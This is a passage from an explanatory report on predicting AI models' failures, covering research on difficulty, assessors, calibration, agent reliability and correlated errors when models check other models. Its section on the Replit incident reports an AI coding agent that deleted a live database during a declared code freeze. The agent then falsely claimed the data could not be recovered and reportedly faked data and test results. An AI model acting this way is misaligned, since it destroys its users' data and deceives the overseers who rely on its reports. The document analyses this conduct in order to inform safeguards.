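The stronger model is better for her as long as the penalty for a mistake is less than three points. With a larger penalty, she would do better with the weaker one, even though it can't answer any question that the stronger one gets wrong. If she knew about the gap in single-variable calculus, the stronger model would earn 160 points whatever the penalty.

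Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal of this kind is possible for any two imperfect models when one can answer everything the other can. They also looked for it in eight real models, scoring how well people's estimated beliefs matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.57) when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392).

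The theoretical point is stronger than this measurement. Because the penalty is so heavy, the score mostly reflects how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong, which averaged a little over 60% for both models. The score is also scaled so that making fewer mistakes doesn't improve it, although a user who was equally confident in GPT-4 and Alpaca would have received fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. Finally, the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer, while regular users see many.

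### Difficulty concordance

Users could still predict a model's failures from how hard people find a question if there were some range of easy questions that the model always got right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a range in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024). Ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family, built by the scientific collaboration BigScience.

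The models answered five kinds of question:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- multiple-choice science, from basic facts to graduate level
- transforming information, for example removing part of a schedule and correcting the times

The researchers rated every question from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. They asked the models each question in 15 natural wordings and classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that did not answer the question.

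*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model fails more often on what people find harder. Suppose one model gets everything right on the five easiest of ten levels and everything wrong on the rest, while another gets 95% right on the easiest level, 85% on the next and so on down to 5%. Both average 50% and do worse as questions get harder. But under this study's strict version of concordance, only the first model's is perfect, because a user can trust it completely up to level five.

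Human difficulty was a useful guide to the models' overall success, which fell in nearly every case as questions got harder. But the models failed some of the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty level in any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Its one nearly safe range was in science, where it was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. The press release from the Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, omits this exception when it quotes a researcher as finding no "safe zone".

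Avoidance fell sharply in models trained to follow instructions and produce responses that human raters prefer, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4. Incorrect answers replaced much of it. Avoidance also rarely increased with difficulty, so users could not assume that a model that answered a hard question was able to answer it correctly. Part of the decline is less worrying because much of the early models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution, although users would not have mistaken that text for an answer. When later models did avoid a question, their responses were more often statements such as "I don't know."

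In a separate experiment, people judged whether models' answers were correct and could say they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, and the rate was low enough for safe use only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. They recognized when a question was hard but did not reject more answers as a result. This experiment tests whether people can detect an error in an answer they have seen, which is a different skill from predicting one. A non-expert may rightly expect a model to struggle with graduate chemistry but be unable to check its answer.

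### Reservations and newer models

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants were not experts and that they did not test models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2024) had similar reservations about the study. Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought that few people use language models for anagrams or long additions, which are unusually hard for these models. Pablo Haya Coll tried o1-preview on the paper's example questions and found that it did clearly better on the ones GPT-4 had failed.

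The researchers then published a document listing further failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The examples are hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened in late 2024 but not how often. They fit Haya Coll's impression, since a model can fail easy questions much less often and still fail some.

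The study's figures therefore describe models that hardly anyone uses now, and simple addition is a poor test of a model that can run code. But the mismatch persisted in models released in 2026, which still failed many of the altered riddles and pictures described earlier, though people got most of them right. Both tests target known weaknesses, so they can't show how large the mismatch is in everyday use.

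### Whether odd errors put people off

If people take a failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence, they may stop using a model that is still good at harder tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a related idea with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real answers that other parents had rated as useless. Some of these answers were much closer to the question than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, a close answer might explain where to install it, while a distant one might give advice on baby food.

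The two kinds of answer were equally unhelpful, but the stranger ones reduced trust much more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Very few went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people). Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so some parents may have given up a good tool because its mistakes were unlike a person's.

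Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found less sign of this reaction. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex of the ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price if it was no higher than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

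| | Average bid |
|---|---|
| Tool failed on 1 of 10 diagrams | $0.27 |
| Tool failed on 3 of 10 | $0.24 |
| Tool failed on 5 of 10 | $0.21 |
| Failures on simple diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More failures lowered the bids, but the kind of diagram made no significant difference. The experiment had enough participants to rule out a large effect, but not an effect of a cent or two. Bids were an imprecise measure of trust in the tool. A participant who cared only about the expected payment and believed in a 90% chance of success would have bid close to $0.45. The average bid was $0.27, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted that they could.

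Two further results suggest that failures on simple diagrams still affected what people thought. People who saw these failures reported a slightly less favourable change in how useful they expected AI to be. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five failures on simple diagrams led to lower bids than five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues looked for this second effect only after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation.

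The researchers explain the main result by distinguishing *alignment*, how well a tool's abilities match what the user already expects, from *clarity*, how sure the user is about where its limits lie. People know what a calculator can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In this experiment, the failures formed a plain pattern in both conditions, so clarity may have been equally high. Participants might have reacted differently to failures with no visible pattern, which the researchers propose to test next.

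### Whether people can learn the pattern

A user who knows where a tool fails can decide which of its answers to accept. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between a system's successes and its errors its *error boundary*. They argue that a person and an AI often do best together when each can make up for the other's weaknesses. As with the hypothetical self-driving systems described earlier, a boundary that depends on one visible feature, such as winding roads, should be easier to learn than one that follows no simple rule.

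Few experiments have addressed this question. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors conference paper, reported that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn a very simple rule for when to choose an AI over a person. They labelled problems blue if people find them easy and green if people find them hard. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then assigned ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the green problems to the AI and the blue ones to people.

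When the researchers presented the AI with a name and a human manner, 55% of participants chose this plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% chose this plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but participants were assigned at random and the problems were the same, so the difference must come from what they expected of the AI.

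The experiment is weaker evidence that people fail to learn from experience. Someone who split the 30 blue problems evenly would have seen 15 attempts by people and 15 by the AI. People solved 78% of blue problems and the AI solved 66%, but in about 30% of such samples the AI would do at least as well as people by chance, so even a perfect statistician would often have reached the wrong conclusion. The mistake also made little difference to the score, since giving the AI all 20 problems yields 13.2 correct answers on average and the best plan yields 14.4. Real users face a harder task, because their questions aren't colour-coded and they often don't find out whether an answer was right.

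The mismatch therefore comes from both people and models. People bring expectations that suit other people, and the black-box result suggests that a different presentation can weaken them. But even people with corrected expectations could not have used human difficulty to predict which school problems ChatGPT would fail, because the two were unrelated. They would have needed another cue, and there may not have been one that a person could see, though software might still find one. A model's errors would be easier to anticipate if they followed human difficulty, even for users who know nothing about the model. Simple, visible limits would also help users who are willing to learn them.

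Training users might help too. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest teaching them not to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, and Anthis and colleagues suggest telling them about a tool's error pattern, but neither study tested its suggestion. Such lessons would also need updating as models change. Someone who had learned to distrust GPT-4 with second-letter acronyms would have been wrong to distrust o1-preview with them.

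Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes how users can keep outdated beliefs about where a system is reliable. In his economic model, larger systems are more reliable on average but are still likely to fail on some tasks, so users gain a lot from knowing how reliable a system is on each task. If they use it only where they already trust it, they never discover that it has improved elsewhere. Gans suggests interfaces that encourage people to try tasks near the edge of what they trust and make the answers easy to check.

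## Forecasting failures with software and with the model's own confidence

An *assessor* is a program that learns to forecast another system's success on individual tasks. It can compare thousands of a model's past successes and failures, which no user has time to do, so it may find patterns that people miss. Users can also ask the model itself how confident it is. Either way, they get a number for each task and have to decide how high it must be before they rely on the answer.

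### How an assessor works

Developers build and use an assessor in four steps:

1. Run the system on a large set of tasks and record whether it succeeds on each one.
2. Describe each task in numbers, for instance by converting its text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning.
3. Train a predictor to estimate the chance of success from this description, and test it on tasks it has not seen.
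4. Show each new task to the assessor first. If the estimate is below a threshold, reject the task or pass it to a person or another system.

An assessor can predict failures on a task it can't do itself. For example, one trained on GPT-4's results could learn that requests to sort words into reverse alphabetical order usually fail.

The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a user should rely on the model only when its chance of success is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the expected gain of 0.9 × 1 equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 9.

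### Scoring a model and an assessor together

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors. An assessor can use the question and the model's internal activity as it reads the question, but not the model's answer. This rule prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. It also lets an assessor that uses only the question reject a question before anyone pays to run the model.

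Pacchiardi and colleagues rank pairs by the share of questions a user could give the model while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. They call this share the *predictably valid region*. Ranking pairs by forecast quality alone would not work, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, and an assessor sorts the questions into four groups:

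| Estimated chance of success | Questions | Right answers | Error rate for this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 200 | 194 | 3.0% |
| 88% | 300 | 264 | 8.4% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 16.5% |
| 41% | 200 | 82 | 25.0% |

The predictably valid region covers 20% of the questions for a user who tolerates a 5% error rate, 50% for one who tolerates 10%, and 80% for one who tolerates 20%. Without the assessor, none of these users could rely on the model, because its overall error rate is 25%.

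Users can give a less accurate model more questions if its failures are easier to forecast. In an illustration by Pacchiardi and colleagues, one system is right 66% of the time and another only 50%, but the second system's assessor, the software that forecasts when it will fail, is much better at its task. Whether users limit the error rate to 1%, 5% or 10%, they can give the second system more questions than the first.

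The region also depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time meets a 20% error limit on the whole test without any forecasts. The region therefore reflects forecasting only when the limit is below the model's error rate, so researchers will have to use stricter limits as models improve.

### What simple assessors could predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They paired each model with twelve simple assessors, each combining one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three kinds of predictor. The most accurate model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the questions right.

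They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each assessor ranked the questions. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Most of the assessors did little better than guessing, and the best scored about 0.7.

The best pairs had fairly large regions at a 20% error limit, which is lenient for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and 5%, and were close to zero for every pair at stricter limits. These assessors would be of little use where even one error in a hundred is too many.

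Software may be able to forecast better than these results show, because the assessors used only the text of the question, although the rules also allow them to use the model's internal activity. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier assessor, covering more than 100 tasks, that predicted models' success better than the models' own confidence did. They also cite a test in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted GPT-4's successes, so even a weak assessor may do about as well as a person.

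The researchers then applied assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The predictably valid regions were smaller, and different pairs ranked highest. The size of a region also depends on how accurate the models are on the new problems, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much the forecasts worsened. But the change in ranking means a developer can't safely choose an assessor for new tasks based on its results on familiar ones.

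### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that works from the text may learn patterns specific to the tasks in its training data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each task by what it demands of whoever attempts it. Its 18 rubrics each define a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

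For example, in one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. This task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The amount of work has a separate scale because a task can be hard without requiring much ability. Ten simple sums require no more arithmetic skill than one, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake. Another measure, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck.

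The researchers used a language model to apply the rubrics, which let them rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They checked that its ratings agreed with people's. To build a system's *ability profile*, they run the system on these questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. They summarise each curve as a single ability score.

Suppose a system's scores on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The task exceeds the system's ability only on the second scale. This shortfall is enough to forecast failure, and it gives a reason that a person can understand and check.

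To make more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train an assessor on the ratings and a system's past results. In tests on 15 language models, its forecasts were better than those of assessors that used the text directly or fine-tuned a language model, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data. This may be because a new task can make familiar demands even if its wording is unfamiliar. For example, a tax question and a cookery question may both require three steps of arithmetic.

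This advantage is relative, so the forecasts may still not be good enough for users who can tolerate very few errors. Some of the predictive power comes from how unusual, long or guessable a question is, rather than from the abilities it requires.

The scales could also miss failures that are peculiar to models. A rater would probably give the same scores to counting 29 letters and counting 30, although GPT-4 was far worse at counting 29. An assessor that used only these ratings would then give both questions the same estimate. Adding a measure of how common the answer is might help, but someone would first have to suspect that it mattered.

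### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be right on average without showing which answers are wrong. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. *Discrimination*, measured by AUROC, is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks. It could report a confidence of 70% every time, or it could report 90% whenever it succeeds and 50% whenever it fails:

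| | Always 70% | 90% on successes, 50% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier loss | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Failures found by checking the 30 least confident answers | 9 on average | All 30 |

To calculate the calibration error, we group the tasks by confidence and find the difference between confidence and the success rate in each group. We then average the differences, weighting each by the group's share of the tasks. An agent that always reports 70% has one group and no difference. With the other way of reporting, the agent succeeds on all the tasks in the 90% group and none in the 50% group, so

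calibration error = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower loss is better. The loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for constant confidence and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.082 for varying confidence.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A user who has seen enough results can learn to treat 90% as near certainty and 50% as a warning, at least on similar tasks. But if the agent always reports 70%, reinterpreting the score doesn't help. If that figure is accurate, the user can expect about 30 failures in every 100 tasks but can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

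The Brier loss combines both properties, but it also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a loss of 0.09, almost as low as the 0.082 of the agent that ranks its answers perfectly. Yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the dependence on accuracy makes Brier losses awkward to compare between models.

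### How well agents know when they have failed

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these properties in agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

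Each agent attempted every task five times. After an attempt, the researchers showed the agent the record of what it had done and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because most users of commercial models can't see the probabilities or internal activity behind an answer.

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, particularly Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But all the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

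Discrimination did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Still, most models' confidence there was already of some use for picking out wrong answers. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a very low level. For most models, discarding the least confident τ-bench answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

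The τ-bench figures are also less certain because they cover only 26 tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails about five of them, so one or two unusual tasks could change how well its confidence seems to predict failure. Repeating each task five times adds attempts but no new tasks.

Errors in the benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in the true answer appears to be confident in an error. The researchers found that the agents' measured predictability was almost always better on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the full set.

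### How consistently agents succeed

The same study measured whether agents succeed on the same tasks each time. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. With only five runs, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would still average about 0.2. Unlike error-incoherence, this measure treats consistent success and consistent failure alike.

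Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. This was true even though the temperature was set to zero where possible, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in different orders.

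An agent's inconsistency limits how accurately its failures can be forecast from the task alone. An assessor given only the task can estimate how often the agent fails but not which attempts will fail, as with the model that misreads invoice dates on a random fifth of its attempts. A confidence score could predict failures better if it reflected what happened during a particular attempt, such as an error message that the agent never resolved.

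Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways to approach a task. But there are probably also more tasks that smaller models fail in every run, and this measure counts such failures as consistent.

The researchers combined consistency, predictability and robustness (how well agents cope with rewording, tool failures and changes in data format) into an overall reliability score. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The researchers measured predictability in it with the Brier loss, so some of the improvement may just reflect the models' higher accuracy.

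Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each. Other software around the same models could produce different results. They add that other researchers might choose different measures, and that testing at zero temperature may make agents look more reliable than they would be with settings that maximise accuracy.

### When experts' ratings are a better guide

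A model's own confidence can be less useful than a person's judgement of the task. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The 405 questions came from studies published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, while human experts answering questions in their own fields scored about 20%.

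Models and experts also used a 1-to-5 scale to rate their confidence in each answer, the difficulty of the question, and its *feasibility*, meaning how far someone could predict the result without running the experiment. The models' own ratings were only weakly and inconsistently related to their accuracy. The experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility predicted the models' accuracy better.

Feasibility was the clearer guide of the two. These are the results when neither the experts nor the model received extra background information:

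| Experts' feasibility rating | Questions | Experts' accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% | 48% |

Opus 4.5 was about four times as accurate on the questions that experts considered most feasible as on those they considered impossible. The experts' difficulty ratings separated its successes less well. Its accuracy was 27% on questions with a difficulty of 2 and 14% on those with a difficulty of 5. (It was 20% on the easiest questions, but there were only ten of those.)

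Some models hardly varied their confidence ratings. OpenAI's o3 gave a confidence of 4 on about 385 of the 405 questions, so most of its answers could not be ranked by confidence. Giving the models background information chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

GPT-5.2 was right on about 8% of the questions where its confidence was 2 and 24% of those where it was 4, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing the models' accuracy as about 20% regardless of confidence. A researcher could use the model's confidence to discard some of the worst predictions, but even the more confident predictions were wrong about three times out of four.

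The experts succeeded at judging feasibility, which is largely a property of the question. If existing knowledge doesn't determine an experiment's result, neither people nor models can reliably predict it, whatever strategy they use. By contrast, how hard people found school mathematics problems did not predict ChatGPT's failures on them. A school problem contains everything needed to solve it, so failure depends more on the solver, and people and models can fail for different reasons.

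The format of the questions may account for some of the pattern. Models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on those that required a numerical answer. If experts also rated the numerical questions as less feasible, their ratings would partly reflect the format. A fairer test of their judgement would compare questions within each format.

### New tasks and updated models

All these methods use past results to forecast new ones, so they become less reliable when either the tasks or the model changes. Training an assessor on exam questions provides no direct evidence about a model's ability to book flights. Demand ratings should help forecast results on a new task if it requires a familiar mix of abilities, but they can't reveal a weakness that none of the earlier tasks exposed.

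Updating a model can make an assessor wrong even when the tasks stay the same. An assessor trained on GPT-4's results would have wrongly rejected second-letter acronym tasks for o1-preview, just as an experienced GPT-4 user might have. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the assessor would approve tasks that the new version can no longer do. Rabanser and colleagues note that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. They recommend automatically rerunning the reliability tests after each update to check for significant changes.

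Retraining an assessor requires new results from the updated model, which takes time and money. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work on assessors that share information across many models, which reduces the number of questions each new model has to answer. With the demand scales, developers can reuse the task ratings and only have to measure the model again. They may not need all 16,108 questions for this, because Zhou and colleagues found that a much smaller subset gave consistent ability profiles.

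### Confidence after the work is done

The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study reported their confidence only after finishing each task. For a GAIA question, this can still be early enough, because the user can check or ignore a low-confidence answer before relying on it. But in τ-bench, an agent may already have cancelled a booking or issued a refund by the time it reports low confidence, so the score can only prompt someone to repair the damage.

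Confidence scores collected at the end of a task may also overstate how well an agent could predict its success at the start. By the end, the agent has seen which tools failed and how the customer responded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer's reactions may have helped agents judge their success on τ-bench. An agent deciding whether to accept the task would not have this information.

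An assessor can make its forecast before the agent starts, but it can't account for what goes wrong during the task. A program that monitored the agent as it worked could combine the forecast with evidence from the task so far, and pause the agent before an irreversible step. Rabanser and colleagues propose looking for warning signs, such as a sudden change in how often an agent calls its tools, but they have not yet tested whether these signs predict failure.

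## Why foreseeable failure matters for safety

A warning that an agent may fail helps only if someone can act on it, by checking the work, limiting the agent's access or giving the task to someone else. The case for measuring foreseeability separately from accuracy starts from the cost of such safeguards:

1. People can check or restrict only part of what a system does.
2. They put their safeguards where they expect it to fail.
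3. A safeguard prevents harm only if it covers the place where the failure happens.
4. So if two systems fail equally often and their failures are equally harmful, the one whose failures people foresee does less harm.

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions and get 20 wrong. A reviewer has time to check 100 actions and notices 80% of the errors she looks at. The first agent goes wrong only when it changes payment details, which it does 100 times. She checks those changes and catches 16 errors, so four remain. The second agent's errors are scattered, so a check of 100 actions covers two of them on average, and about 18 remain. To do as little harm as the first agent, the second could make only about four errors instead of 20.

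Rabanser and colleagues go further and prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That can't be right in general, because if the second agent made only two errors, it would be safer than the first even without review. The argument also depends on all errors being equally harmful, but a predictable payment error may do more harm than several unpredictable typing errors.

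### How aviation and nuclear engineering plan for failure

Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and set an explicit probability for each class. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by watching a prototype. Engineers have to work out how the aircraft could fail, estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates.

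The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of possible failure modes in reactors. A list of parts isn't enough, because one event can disable several parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But if a flood disables both pumps once in 10,000 times, they fail together about 100 times as often.

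Both industries also restrict how their systems behave, which makes the forecasts easier to trust. Flight-critical software must run deterministically, and reactor computers must respond within set times. Some systems switch to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

These precedents support the principle that an average success rate is not enough. They help less with applying it to language models, because engineers know a pump's parts and how they wear out, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a model. Developers can still limit what a model is able to do.

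### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

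A code freeze works among developers because nearly everyone who knows about it complies. Here it was only an instruction, with no software enforcing it. The agent had direct access to the live data, and Lemkin's team had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. The freeze guarded against a colleague's untimely change, but not against an agent that did not follow instructions.

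The agent also undermined the next safeguard, data recovery. It told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, and its false claim about the rollback delayed the recovery. The freeze depended on the agent's compliance and the recovery on its advice, so one unreliable component weakened both safeguards.

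Most of the public record of the incident comes from Lemkin. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, since models can misdescribe even how they add two numbers. It is also debatable whether the failure was foreseeable. Lemkin did not foresee it, but an engineer at Replit who knew that models sometimes ignore instructions could have.

Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's current documentation describes agent sessions as connected to the development database. To design this separation, people only have to foresee that an agent might run a destructive command, not when or why it will. Foreseeing a class of failures is much easier than predicting individual ones, but it is not always enough. An agent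 that issues refunds needs access to live accounts, so someone still has to decide which refunds to check.

### Whether errors should be human-like

Schneier and Sanders want AI mistakes to be more human-like because existing safeguards would then catch them. Xu and colleagues, who proposed misclassification agreement, argue that because modern AI systems are hard to interpret directly, evidence that they process information as people do could be another reason to trust them. But similar errors on tested inputs don't guarantee similar errors elsewhere, and people are not reliable at everything.

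How much it helps for a model to make human-like mistakes depends on the kind of check. Counting the instruments after surgery reveals a missing clamp regardless of why the surgeon overlooked it, because counting does not repeat the judgement that failed. A second opinion repeats the original judgement, so if the same early symptom misleads both a doctor and a model, the model's agreement will only make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

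Suppose a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients. When they agree, the doctor acts on the diagnosis. When they disagree, she looks again and picks one of the two diagnoses. For simplicity, suppose also that whenever both are wrong about a patient, they give the same wrong diagnosis.

| | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 80 | 180 |
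| Final errors if she settles 50% of disagreements correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Final errors if she settles 80% correctly | 76 | 46 |
| Final errors if she settles all correctly | 60 | 10 |

A model that errs differently from the doctor could prevent far more misdiagnoses, but only if she can tell which of them is right when they disagree. She also has to take a second look at more than twice as many patients. Knowing where the model tends to fail would help her settle the disagreements, so a model that errs differently is more useful when its errors are foreseeable.

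Hospitals that test for shared errors, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, would therefore also need to measure how well their clinicians settle disagreements with the model. Results outside medicine give reason for caution, since GPT-5.4 missed many of the mistakes people made in grid puzzles, and people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment often accepted models' wrong answers.

Combining models that make different errors also helps only under certain conditions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the majority vote of every possible group of three from 15 models with the group's best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points worse on hard questions and 2 points worse on easier ones, because weaker members outvoted the strongest. When the members were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of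 2.7 points. On a second benchmark, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

A person may be a more independent check on a model than another model is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

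### When one model checks another

Many developers now use models to check other models' work, since people can't read it all. Suppose a worker and a checker each err on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, they err together on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If their errors overlap, then

share of items both get wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 + kappa × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Kappa | Both err | Share of the worker's errors that the checker misses |
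|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a kappa of 0.5, this checker lets more errors through than an independent one that is wrong half the time, which would miss 5%. (The independent checker would be useless for another reason, since it would also reject half of the correct work.)

If the checker solves each item itself and compares answers, it misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. At the 60% rate, the checker in the example with a kappa of 0.5 would miss errors on 3.3% of items. On a second leaderboard, with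 349 models and usually more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues used strong models in place of the answer key to score the others. These judges marked shared errors as correct, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated the more accurate ones.

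Some wrong options attract almost everyone, so a baseline that assumes random choice sets the expected agreement too low. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the expected agreement on each question from how often other models' wrong answers match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that combines accuracy, the choice of wrong answer and the models' probabilities. They call it *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities two models give to an option, then

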